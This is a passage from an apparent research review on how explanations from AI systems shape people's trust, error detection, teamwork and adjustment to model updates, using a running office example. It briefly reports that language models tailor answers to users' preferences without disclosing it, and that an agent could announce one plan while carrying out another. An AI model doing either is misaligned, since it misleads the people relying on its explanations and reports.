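Explanations made people more confident whether the answer was right or wrong, in line with the rise that Hong and Roth found. They also made people less curious. Participants could write down a follow-up question, although the assistant would not reply. When the answer was wrong and came without sources, 65% wrote one if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was. Asking fewer questions is a problem for a team, because people find and repair misunderstandings largely by asking.

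Confidence and accuracy can also rise together. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that involved evaluating trust, with and without explanations from a language model. With explanations, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%. Persuasion alone could have produced both gains if most of the explanations supported right answers.

Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at just under half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were unplanned and occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions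 may have contributed to the difference.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers from a fact-checking dataset with either a sound or a deliberately flawed rationale. For example, the assistant correctly said that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed rationale placed it in California before reaching the same conclusion. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt.

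People accepted 94% of the answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. The closing sentence had a slightly larger effect, as people accepted 96% of answers when it expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt. One sentence about confidence, which a model can easily generate, can therefore matter as much as a factual error in the reasoning. Whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or on request made no significant difference. Because the answers were the dataset's own, the experiment can't show how often a sound-looking rationale leads people to accept a wrong answer.

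Many of these participants said they read the rationale to check the model's logic. Some became wary when an answer seemed right but the reasoning supported a different one. However, they accepted many answers with flawed rationales, so they were less strict than their comments suggest.

### Fluent arguments for wrong answers

If an AI system is wrong, its explanation may be a well-written argument for the wrong conclusion. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured how much such arguments add to the effect of a wrong verdict on people's beliefs. 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. About half the participants saw only the verdict, and the others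 also saw an explanation for it.

The reasons came from GPT-3, now a very old model. For each headline, the researchers had it complete "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", then selected the better results. "Deceptive" in the paper's title therefore means that the text argued for a wrong verdict, not that the model intended to mislead anyone. An ordinary error with a good explanation would look the same to a reader.

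A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and giving a reason for the verdict raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and giving a reason lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the reason increased the verdict's effect by more than 40%.

For false headlines, belief depended on whether the reason supported the verdict. One headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", and the reason described a nationwide bus tour. Such a tour, even if real, wouldn't show that the headline was true. Belief was 0.35 points lower when the reason didn't support the verdict than when it did, which roughly cancels the effect of giving a reason. For true headlines that the system called false, the researchers found no significant difference.

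People who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were not measurably harder to mislead. People who said they knew the topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a reason, though they rated their own knowledge and may have overestimated it.

Danry and colleagues also found that reasons for wrong verdicts changed people's ratings more than reasons for right ones. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may explain this. A simpler explanation may be that a right verdict often confirms what the reader already thinks, which leaves less room for their rating to change.

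### Preferred formats and useful ones

Product teams often choose an explanation format by asking users which one they like. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared users' preferences with how well they found errors. Fifty people recruited in university classes saw GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The researchers had inserted one error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the texts. If a participant reported an error in a text that had none, this was a false alarm.

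| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Inserted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer with little reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by a solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

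The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was second worst for both false alarms and locating errors. Plain step-by-step reasoning was best for both. The series of smaller problems, which participants had most often chosen as the best format for critical evaluation, did well for locating errors but caused the most false alarms.

Preference was not simply the reverse of usefulness, since plain reasoning tied for second place. Each person also saw each format only once in this part of the study, so the gap between the lowest and highest false-alarm rates comes to only about three people. The differences in how well people located errors are larger and give a better reason to doubt that a visible plan makes mistakes easier to find.

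In the entrance-exam study, people's sense of having understood was also unreliable. Participants said that the one-sided justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the full trace, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the justifications afterwards. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found a trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

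*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. Summaries of the reasoning raised trust and made the system more pleasant to use, but they didn't improve people's performance on the task. Full traces from an open-weight model made performance worse. People substantially overestimated their own performance in every condition. Ruth would most likely see a summary, so she may come to trust the system more without judging its recommendations any better.

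### When a reader can check

The leading account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps only as far as it lets the reader verify the answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that spelling out a system's reasoning is not enough, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like. A reader can easily check a route drawn through a maze by following the line, but a paragraph of reasons does little to help them check a forecast of next month's hospital admissions.

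Cost matters as well. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they expect to gain. If an explanation doesn't make checking any cheaper, people will rely on wrong answers as much as before. A simple version of this trade-off says that checking is worthwhile when

p × q × L > c,

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal it, L is the loss from acting on a wrong output and c is the cost of the check.

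Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that lateness was not the real reason for the recommendation. She could test this by running the system repeatedly with and without the old memo in the folder, which would take an hour. If there is a problem, the test has an 80% chance of exposing it, which would save Owen's two days, or 16 hours. The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.8 × 16, or about 2.6 hours, so she should run the test. But after reading a fluent explanation, she may think the chance of a problem is only 5%. The expected saving then falls to about 0.6 hours, less than the hour the test takes, so she skips a test that would have been worth doing.

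So an explanation can help by making a check easier or more likely to succeed, and it can do harm by making the check seem unnecessary. Readers can easily check for contradictory population figures or a reason that doesn't support its verdict, because they need only the text. They can also easily find an inserted calculation error when the calculation is set out in a few plain steps. But the participants who looked for the sentence that steered the model could not check their choice by reading, and they did hardly better than chance.

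Sources help readers only partly because readers check them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none and just under 20% for those without links. About half of the overall improvement came from cases where the participant opened no link. The people who opened links may also have already been more careful.

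Most of these experiments measured how well people could check an answer, but Ruth's plans for next month depend on what caused the answer. An explanation with good sources could help her judge this week's recommendation and still leave her with the wrong expectation about what the system will do when the delays end.

### One reader and one question

The experiments left out much of what happens to an explanation in a team. Participants read the text themselves, judged a series of unrelated answers and then left. Owen, by contrast, acted on Ruth's version of the explanation. If the original had contained a contradiction or a doubtful source, he might never have seen it.

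Most participants also could not question the system. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. The researchers then had them repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts, and only 3 of 47 final answers changed. The study is too small to show that questions don't help, but being able to ask is not enough when people don't know what to ask about.

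Team members also know different things. Owen may know that the pharmacy chain is replacing its server this month and that the delays will end by themselves. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people played hiring managers who screened candidates with the help of a language model. They saw none of the model's reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. Seeing the reasoning made them trust the system more and use less of what only they knew. In a team, the same effect could remove much of the benefit of involving Owen.

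Working with a system every week also gives people a chance to learn from its mistakes. The participants in the experiment with sources received no feedback on their answers, so they could not discover when the assistant's explanations were misleading. Ruth sees how each forecast turns out, so she might gradually learn which explanations to doubt, or she might stop reading them after a run of good forecasts. An experiment lasting under an hour can't show which would happen.

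Scores for individual readers don't show how much a second reader would help. Suppose Ruth and Owen each accept 58% of wrong recommendations, the rate for one-sided justifications in the entrance-exam study. If they judge independently and act only when both agree, they will act on 34% of them (0.58²). If the same justifications always convince both of them, they will act on 58%. Either could happen, since Lim and colleagues found little agreement about which step in an explanation mattered most, while Levy and colleagues found majorities that were mostly wrong. Ruth told Owen why the feed had to go before he had thought about it himself, so he was less likely to judge independently.

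## Experiments with people and AI systems doing a task together

Reading an explanation takes some of the attention that a person needs for their other work in a team. The experiments in this section therefore measure both what people learn about a software partner and how well they perform with it. Several of the partners follow fixed rules instead of running on a language model, so the researchers know that the explanation is true.

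### Partners whose whole policy fits on a screen

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues had people build a house in the video game Minecraft with a software partner. The house needed 89 objects of eight kinds. The partner could gather materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build. The person could not send the partner messages but could always see its screen.

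Two small decision trees controlled the partner. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that to choose the partner's next action. Each tree reached one of four outcomes after two yes-or-no questions, so the screen could show the complete policy. The researchers compared three displays: no explanation, a short phrase giving the trees' current output, and the full trees with the active branch highlighted.

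They first measured situation awareness, meaning how well people know what is going on around them. Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes they had to answer questions at three levels:

- perception, such as what the partner is doing now
- comprehension, such as which facts the partner's policy takes into account
- projection, such as what the partner will do next or would do if the inputs changed

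Explanations made no difference to perception, presumably because people could already see both players' screens. Both the phrase and the full trees improved comprehension. Only the full trees measurably improved projection. Projection is close to what tests of counterfactual simulatability measure.

In a second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house themselves while the researchers timed them. Each person built it once alone and then three times with the partner, once with each display. The solo times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster people experts and the other 13 novices.

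Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the full trees did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations, and even slower when they saw both trees instead of only the one that chose the partner's actions. So the display that was best for predicting the partner did not speed up either group.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the display took more of the experts' attention than it was worth. The partner was designed to be cooperative, so experts may have already expected most of what it did. Both experts and novices still rated the partner with the full trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations.

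The division into experts and novices came from the data and left small groups, so other researchers would need to repeat the result before anyone designs displays around it. The people in the first experiment were also only watching, so they could study the trees without neglecting any building work.

### Letting people change the partner

Understanding a partner is of limited use to someone who can't act on that understanding. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soups. A human player put an ingredient on the central counter for an AI partner to pick up, which would have saved them both a lot of walking. The partner's training had not prepared it for this, and it stood still for about 80% of the remaining game.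 When the human gave up and worked separately, as the partner did, the pair scored 40 points instead of 0.

The researchers then tested whether people would do better if they could edit their partner. Fifty people, ten in each of five groups, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. The groups differed in what happened between rounds:

| Partner's policy | Between rounds |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | The person could view and edit it |
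| Decision tree | The software retrained it on the person's play and showed the result |
| Decision tree, never changed | The person could view it |
| The same unchanged tree | The person saw nothing |
| Neural network, never changed | The person saw nothing |

Two of the groups had the same partner and differed only in whether they could see its tree. Seeing the tree gave no measurable advantage in either kitchen. In the kitchen where players could choose whether to cooperate, people who could edit the tree scored higher than people who could only view it, and they improved from round to round. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the players to hand items across, no group improved significantly.

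The neural network was the strongest partner overall, although its lead over the editable tree was not significant in the kitchen with optional cooperation. This result is weak evidence about the value of explanations, because the network was already the better player. In simulations before the experiment, it scored 403 and 295 points in the two kitchens, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees.

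Ratings of the editing tool varied widely and averaged 58. The researchers counted ratings above 75 as good and below 35 as poor. In the kitchen where editing helped, people who were familiar with decision trees improved more than others.

This kind of explanation can show people what to change. If a player replaces "get an onion" with "get a dish" in the tree, the partner follows the new rule and the tree still describes the partner accurately. Ruth can also edit her system, for instance by adding the instruction "keep late feeds if at least half the days are there". But the instruction is only more text for the model to process, so she would have to test whether it works as intended.

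### Better predictions without better teamwork

Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, studied explanations of who should do what. Participants worked with two software agents on two simulated emergencies, repairing damage on a naval ship and rescuing victims from collapsed buildings. Team members had different skills and could ask each other to take over jobs. An agent declined if, for example, the job was too far away or it already had much more to do than the team member who asked. Each participant did one task with agents that gave reasons for their requests and replies, and the other with agents that gave none.

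After each task, the 36 participants included in the analysis saw new situations and predicted what an agent would do, such as whether HAL would accept a request from SKY. Their average score was 0.74 after working with agents that explained themselves and 0.59 after working with agents that did not. Participants earned credit for naming valid reasons as well as for correct predictions, so part of the gain may come from people repeating reasons they had read.

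However, participants found the collaboration equally fluent with and without explanations. They reported slightly less mental effort with explanations, but the article is inconsistent about whether that difference is significant. Schadd and colleagues give no completion times for the teams that included people, so the teams may still have differed in speed.

Whether a team benefits from what people learn about a partner depends on which decisions that knowledge affects. The explanations helped people predict when an agent would accept a job, but did not measurably help them identify the best agent for each job. Knowing the best agent for each job can save a lot of time. In a pilot study with software agents only, teams that knew each member's exact skills and swapped jobs accordingly finished an easy scenario 46% faster than teams with a fixed division of work. But even accurate information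 can slow a team down if its members use it poorly. Agents that also considered distance and workload were slower than those that considered skills alone, which the researchers think may be due to badly chosen thresholds.

The time spent reading matters too. A rough estimate of what explanations save in one round is

time saved = n × (g × s − r),

where n is the number of decisions that depend on predicting the partner, g is the increase in the share of correct predictions, s is the time that a correct prediction saves and r is the time it takes to read an explanation.

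Suppose that a person makes 10 requests per round, explanations raise the share of correct predictions by 15 percentage points, and each correct prediction saves 10 seconds by avoiding a pointless request. If each explanation takes 3 seconds to read, the person saves 15 seconds per round but spends 30 reading, so the team is slower even though the person's mental model is better. If each wrong prediction wasted two minutes instead, the same explanations would save a net two and a half minutes per round. Owen's wrong prediction about the pharmacy feed wasted two days, so explanations could help him and Ruth a great deal if they are true.

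### A language model in the kitchen

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with a partner built on a language model, GPT-4o mini. The 68 participants each made burgers with it in a real-time cooking game. Beef caught fire if left in the pan too long, and the pair lost points for missed orders.

The model was too slow to control every movement, so fixed rules handled routine work and the model added temporary plans. In one version, the model also regularly wrote a short description of the person's habits, such as dealing with the most urgent orders first, and used it to adapt its behaviour. The researchers call this theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else wants or intends. Each participant played three games with this version and three with a version that lacked this ability.

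The researchers also divided people into four groups according to who could send messages. People clicked buttons to send any of 11 prepared messages, and the agent wrote messages of fewer than ten words. The table gives the average of each person's best score with each version.

| Who could send messages | People | Without theory of mind | With theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 164 | 165 |
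| Agent only | 17 | 169 | 170 |
| Person only | 17 | 176 | 169 |
| Neither | 18 | 177 | 181 |

Pairs with two-way messaging scored lowest, about 15 points below pairs without messages, which scored highest. That gap equals the score for one lettuce burger, the menu item worth the fewest points. The groups were small and individual scores varied a lot, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

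People hardly used the buttons. Most of those who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average, and said sending them added to their workload. Most people who could receive messages said it was hard to pay attention to them, and watched what the agent did instead. They judged whether they understood the agent mainly by whether its actions seemed logical and consistent. Some who did read the messages found them useful, because they could see which jobs the agent was already doing and skip those.

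These messages were mostly announcements and requests, not explanations of how the agent made its choices. The model also wrote messages and plans in separate steps, so the agent could announce one thing and do another. Anyone who relied on the agent's actions rather than its messages avoided that problem.

Zhang and colleagues found that theory of mind made no significant difference to the score when the agent played with people. When the agent played with a rule-based program, theory of mind had raised the average score from 116 to 136 points. People may have adapted to the agent without theory of mind, which the program could not do. They felt that the agent with theory of mind understood them better, but as in the Minecraft experiment, the more pleasant partner was not more effective.

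### Explanation as a dialogue

Players in a cooking game have no time for a conversation, but Ruth could spend ten minutes questioning her system. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that such conversations could be much better than a single explanation. In what they call agentic interpretability, the system takes the initiative in helping a person understand it. Over several turns, the system builds a mental model of what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses it to improve the person's mental model of the system.

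They compare this to teaching. A teacher who knows nothing about a student has to guess what to explain or explain everything. A system that had noticed Ruth's assumption about recovered feeds could correct it before she asked. This is close to model reconciliation, in which a robot corrects only the person's mistaken beliefs, but here the system has to work out those beliefs from conversation.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on a cooperative model and that a conversation can miss important behaviour. For high-stakes safety work, they therefore prefer methods that inspect the model's internals. They add that the approach is hard to evaluate because the person's replies are part of the method and no two conversations are the same.

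Another objection is particularly relevant for teams. A chart or a written rule is the same for everyone, but Ruth and Owen would each have a different conversation, and neither would know what the other had learned. The proposed remedy is a written summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. This would help with common ground if both read and checked it.

Adapting an explanation to the listener also has risks. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in undesirable ways. Gema and colleagues showed that models readily tailor answers to a user's preferences, often without disclosing it. An explanation that fits what Ruth already believes would be easy for her to follow, but it might leave out the memo because she never mentioned it.

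### Whether models ask, acknowledge and repair

The case for dialogue depends on a model noticing when its partner has misunderstood. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 40 people and GPT-4.1. That model is stronger than the one in the burger experiment, though OpenAI has released much stronger ones since. The researchers also removed the time pressure of a real-time game and let people type freely. In another experiment, *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026), agents get no instructions about when to speak or act in a colour-matching game, so that the researchers can see what cooperation develops.

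Poelitz and colleagues adapted a puzzle that psychologists had used with pairs of people. A helper sees a pattern of four tiles, and a worker has to recreate it from 24 similar-looking pieces. The two can only communicate by text. A language model was the helper in half of the pairs and the worker in the other half. In half of the pairs, the helper could see the worker's progress. Each pair solved a practice puzzle and then four more that used the same pieces in different arrangements.

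Pairs of people typically get better at such tasks. They agree on short names for the pieces, make fewer mistakes and need fewer words. If the helper can't see the worker's progress, they compensate by asking and confirming more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 differed in several ways:

- They got no more puzzles right in later rounds than in earlier ones.
- When the helper could not see the worker's progress, they made more errors, but they asked for clarification and corrected each other less often, not more.
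- People soon shortened their descriptions to phrases such as "the checkerboard", while the model kept repeating full ones such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern".
- People picked up piece numbers such as "ID 10" from the model, which needed them for its own commands. The adaptation was mostly by people to the model.

The model's replies in the chat logs may explain why asking didn't help more. In one exchange, a person placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it could not see the person's progress and went on to the next piece. A human helper would probably have asked what the board looked like. In other cases, the model kept its assumptions after the person corrected it.

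When the worker and helper could both see the board, workers asked fewer questions over time, and human helpers needed fewer words. But helpers still made frequent corrections, so Poelitz and colleagues doubt that the drop in questions reflects growing understanding. With ten people in each combination of role and view, the experiment can detect only large differences. A separate language model classified the messages as questions, corrections or other types, and may have misclassified some.

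These results weaken the claim that models practice agentic interpretability, but not the case for making it a goal. A system that overlooks a direct question is unlikely to detect a misconception that the person hasn't expressed. However, the failure may result from how the models were trained. Poelitz and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which collaboration improved after researchers adapted models to do more of this checking. The puzzle would be a good test of whether the newest models do better, because a pair can't solve it by sounding agreeable.

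People contribute to the problem too. Poelitz and colleagues describe earlier research in which people were less willing to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI system. For example, Ruth might ask a colleague "do you mean any late feed?" but not think to ask her software.

For her, a shared view would be a table showing what the system currently assumes about each feed next to what it plans to do. If the table came from the settings that the surrounding software uses, she could spot a wrong assumption without asking the right question. She would have to verify a table that the model wrote from scratch, just as she would its other explanations.

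### Explaining a finished episode

Armed forces and hospitals often leave explanations until the work is over. In an after-action review, a team goes through recordings of a mission or training exercise and discusses what went wrong. Military reviews typically classify each error by whether someone misperceived the situation, made a poor decision or carried out a good decision badly.

Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, built a tool for after-action reviews with an AI partner in Minecraft. It plays synchronised videos of what the person and the partner saw, with the partner's decisions marked on a timeline. The person can question GPT-4 about what happened, using a chat window beside the videos. GPT-4 receives a description of the mission, a log of events and the time at which the person paused playback, but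 not the videos themselves.

For example, a player may notice that the partner kept chopping wood when the two already had enough for the whole house. The player can pause there and ask which phase of its decision tree the partner was in. The log records the phase and the active branch, so GPT-4 only has to find the answer and put it into words, much as the language model did for the wheelchair robot.

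The tool also works with a partner run by a language model. In that case, the log contains the partner's conversation and commands, but no rule that produced them. If the player asks for a reason, GPT-4 has to infer one after the fact from another model's behaviour. According to Mayne and colleagues' results, such an explanation might still help with prediction, but it could easily miss a local cause.

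Gu and colleagues have shown that such a tool can be built, but their paper only proposes an experiment on whether it helps. People would play three rounds, with or without using the tool between them, and the researchers would measure how well the teams perform. They might also introduce random faults into the partner's perception, decisions or actions and see whether people can tell which kind of fault occurred. This would be a good test because the researchers would know the correct answer. Two earlier projects that they review used language models to explain the logs of robots working alone. Both had trouble with accuracy, and one produced explanations that were clear but not consistently correct.

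A review in Ruth's office would depend on what the system had recorded. If the log listed every file the system opened, Ruth and Owen could discover that it had read the old memo just before recommending that they drop the feed. They would then know which experiment to run, although the log would not prove that the memo had influenced the recommendation.

### What it costs to explain before, during and after

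People doing a task have to divide their attention between it and any explanation they are given. The Minecraft experts lost time to explanations, and the burger cooks mostly ignored their partner's messages. But an explanation can prevent a mistake only if it arrives beforehand. Short messages about the present, such as what the partner is working on, seem best suited to this, since the people in both games who benefited from explanations in words used brief ones about current actions. Ruth's weekly forecast is less hurried, so she has time to read a longer explanation before she decides.

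People can also learn about a system before they start working with it. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) asked 80 people to place food and a generator in a storm-damaged city, with suggestions from two simulated AI agents that were each right half the time. Each agent also provided a map summarising information about flooding and no-go areas. In some groups the two maps matched, and in others they could conflict. Half the participants received a briefing on how the agents processed this information and what errors to expect in the maps.

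The briefing made people faster and more willing to accept the agents' suggestions. When the maps matched, the briefing made no difference to the quality of their decisions. When the maps conflicted, people with the briefing found the work less demanding but made worse decisions on average than people without it. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the briefing created an illusion of understanding, while people without it noticed the contradictions and checked more of the information. People with the briefing improved significantly over the 12 decisions, but the experiment was too short to show whether they would have overtaken those without it.

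Explaining afterwards avoids the competition for attention, and a whole team can take part, which gives its members a chance to build common ground. The costs are the time it takes and the delay. A review can't rescue the decision under discussion, so it is worthwhile only if the lesson applies to enough later ones:

number of later uses × time saved per use > time spent on the review.

Suppose that Ruth and Owen spend half an hour together reviewing Monday's recommendation, and that what they learn saves them a combined ten minutes a week. They will recover the hour of working time after six weeks. If the provider replaces the model after four weeks and the lesson no longer holds, they will have lost 20 minutes, and more if they keep applying it.

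## Studies of what happens when the system changes

Ruth and Owen's lessons can go out of date even if the model isn't replaced, because a language-model teammate's behaviour can change while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

### Five ways behaviour can change

| What changes | Example in Ruth's office | Who can know | Expectation it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider replaces the model in March | The provider, and customers if it tells them | Almost any, including which cases the system gets right and what its explanations leave out |
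| Instructions | Someone adds "avoid dropping data sources" to the standing prompt | Whoever made the edit: the provider, the firm that built the product or a colleague | How the system weighs one aim against another |
| Memory or context | The system has stored Ruth's complaints about late feeds | Whoever can read the stored notes, perhaps only one user | That everyone gets the same answer to the same question |
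| Tools | Owen connects a new search tool to the project folder | Whoever manages the connections | What the system has read before it answers |
| Nothing, but output varies between runs | One run in five recommends keeping the feed | Anyone who repeats the request | That one answer shows what the system usually does |

The team's own goals and records change too, which can make an unchanged system look different.

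A new tool can change the answers even if the model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures this for retrievers, the programs that find relevant documents, by counting the queries that get worse results after a new retriever replaces an old one. In Ruth's office, a better search tool might find the old memo for the first time.

Memory creates a different problem for a team, because a system that stores separate notes about each user can come to behave differently for Ruth than for Owen. Each of them will then describe "the system" to the other from different experience.

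Random variation is easy to mistake for a change in the system. If the system recommends dropping the feed in 80% of runs, a single recommendation to keep it is weak evidence of a change. Three in a row would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (0.2³), so Ruth would then have good reason to tell Owen that something has changed.

### Update compatibility

When a provider replaces a model, it usually announces an improvement in average accuracy. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the conference paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, gives an example of a problem that this average can hide. A doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate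 but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts those errors because the earlier version was reliable for that group.

Their measure of this problem is update compatibility:

compatibility = (cases that both systems get right) / (cases that the old system gets right).

Suppose an old system is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the person working with it has learned to handle the other 20 correctly. The new system is right on 90, but wrong on 8 of the 80 that the old one got right.

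| | New system right | New system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old system wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The compatibility is 72/80, or 90%. Before the update, the team got all 100 cases right. If the person's habits stay the same, the team now gets 72 of the first 80 right and all of the other 20, so it falls from 100 to 92 although the system improved by ten points. The 18 cases that the system newly gets right add nothing, because the person was already handling them. For a person who handles the remaining cases correctly,

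loss from unchanged habits = old accuracy × (1 − compatibility) = 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 points.

This formula does not include the new system's overall accuracy, which matters only once the person relearns when to step in. Someone who knew which ten cases the new system gets wrong could bring the team back to 100 with half as much work.

Bansal and colleagues also define an update as compatible with one person's mental model if it preserves the system's right answers in the cases where that person trusts it. If Ruth relies on the system to merge feeds and Owen relies on it to write scripts, an update could preserve the right answers for Ruth's feeds but introduce errors into Owen's scripts. Only an update that preserves every right answer is safe for all users.

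The measure requires cases with a known right answer, and a recommendation to drop a late feed may not have one. It also doesn't cover explanations, so an update could keep every answer the same but change the reasons given for them.

### An update in the middle of a game

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with an online game. Players decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with help from an AI partner called Marvin. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so nobody could learn the task. Players could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, for example every blue square. For each object, they either accepted Marvin's answer or pressed "compute", which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Since Marvin was right 80% of the time, a player who always accepted would earn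 nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).

Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For another, the pattern became narrower, so that Marvin made errors on, for instance, only small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For the third, Marvin started to make errors on objects it had previously got right.

The compatible update improved the team's performance, but the incompatible one reduced it below that of teams whose partner never changed, even though Marvin was now more accurate. Performance fell after the update and levelled off again as players learned the new pattern.

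The payments make the game a severe test. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would gain 0.2 cents per object from the higher accuracy, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting a single wrong answer cost 16 cents. Where errors do little harm, an incompatible update could easily be worth having. On the other hand, the players saw the result of each choice immediately, which made relearning fast. Ruth has to wait for the hospital admissions to come in, and she can't learn from a good or bad forecast how the system now treats late feeds.

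### Retraining with a penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible a new classifier is with an old one under ordinary training, which does not aim at compatibility. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for each of three tasks, which were predicting whether convicts would reoffend, whether patients would die in hospital and whether borrowers would default. The second classifier was always better overall, but it got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first had got right. The lowest figure was for deaths in hospital.

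Training works by reducing a loss, a number that grows when the model assigns a low probability to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues added a second term:

new loss = L + λ × D,

where L is the usual loss on an example, and D equals L if the old model got that example right and zero if it did not. The developer chooses λ. The effect is to give some examples more weight. With λ = 2, a mistake on an example that the old model got right counts three times as much as the same mistake on one it got wrong.

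The researchers also tried training the new model to copy the old one's probabilities, which worked less well because the old model's confidence was unreliable. When they penalized new errors instead, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, and later gains reduced it more. They did not test these retrained classifiers with people. The game used error patterns that the researchers had designed.

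### When only the explanation changes

Update compatibility concerns a model's answers, but an update may also change the explanations while the answers stay the same. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, isolated this effect. Participants judged 15 cases with the help of a model, waited for what they believed was a model update, and then judged 15 more. Everyone received the same recommendations throughout. Each explanation named the two features that contributed most to the recommendation. After the update, these features were the same as before, partly different or almost entirely different, depending on the group.

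In the first experiment, 361 people decided whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. They noticed when the explanations changed, but their trust in the model and satisfaction with it did not reliably change.

The second experiment used loan applications, where people have opinions about which features matter. For 394 participants, the early explanations named features that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month in which the applicant's first credit account opened, and the explanations that changed most named sensible features, such as income. Another 412 participants saw explanations change from sensible features to irrelevant ones. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between participants who saw the largest change and those whose explanations stayed the same.

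| Direction of the change | Trust, as reported | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant features to sensible ones | +0.27 | +0.38 |
| Sensible features to irrelevant ones | −0.20 | −0.39 |

The margins of error for the two trust figures just include zero. Both effects were larger and clearer among people who had understood the original model well.

None of this reliably changed how often people adopted the model's recommendations in either experiment. That is arguably the right response, since the recommendations themselves had not changed. But a sudden switch to nonsensical reasons might well signal a fault, and it made people uneasy without making them act differently. Wang and Yin made the changes unusually obvious, so subtler ones would probably have even less effect.

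Two other results matter for teams. Although the first 15 cases repeated three simple patterns, only 330 of the 1,167 participants could correctly answer a question about each pattern. Most participants therefore had no accurate mental model that the update could disrupt. Among the 330 who answered correctly, people who perceived a bigger change in the explanations tended to think the new model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to be improvements, which is how updates are usually advertised.

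### What language models lose between versions

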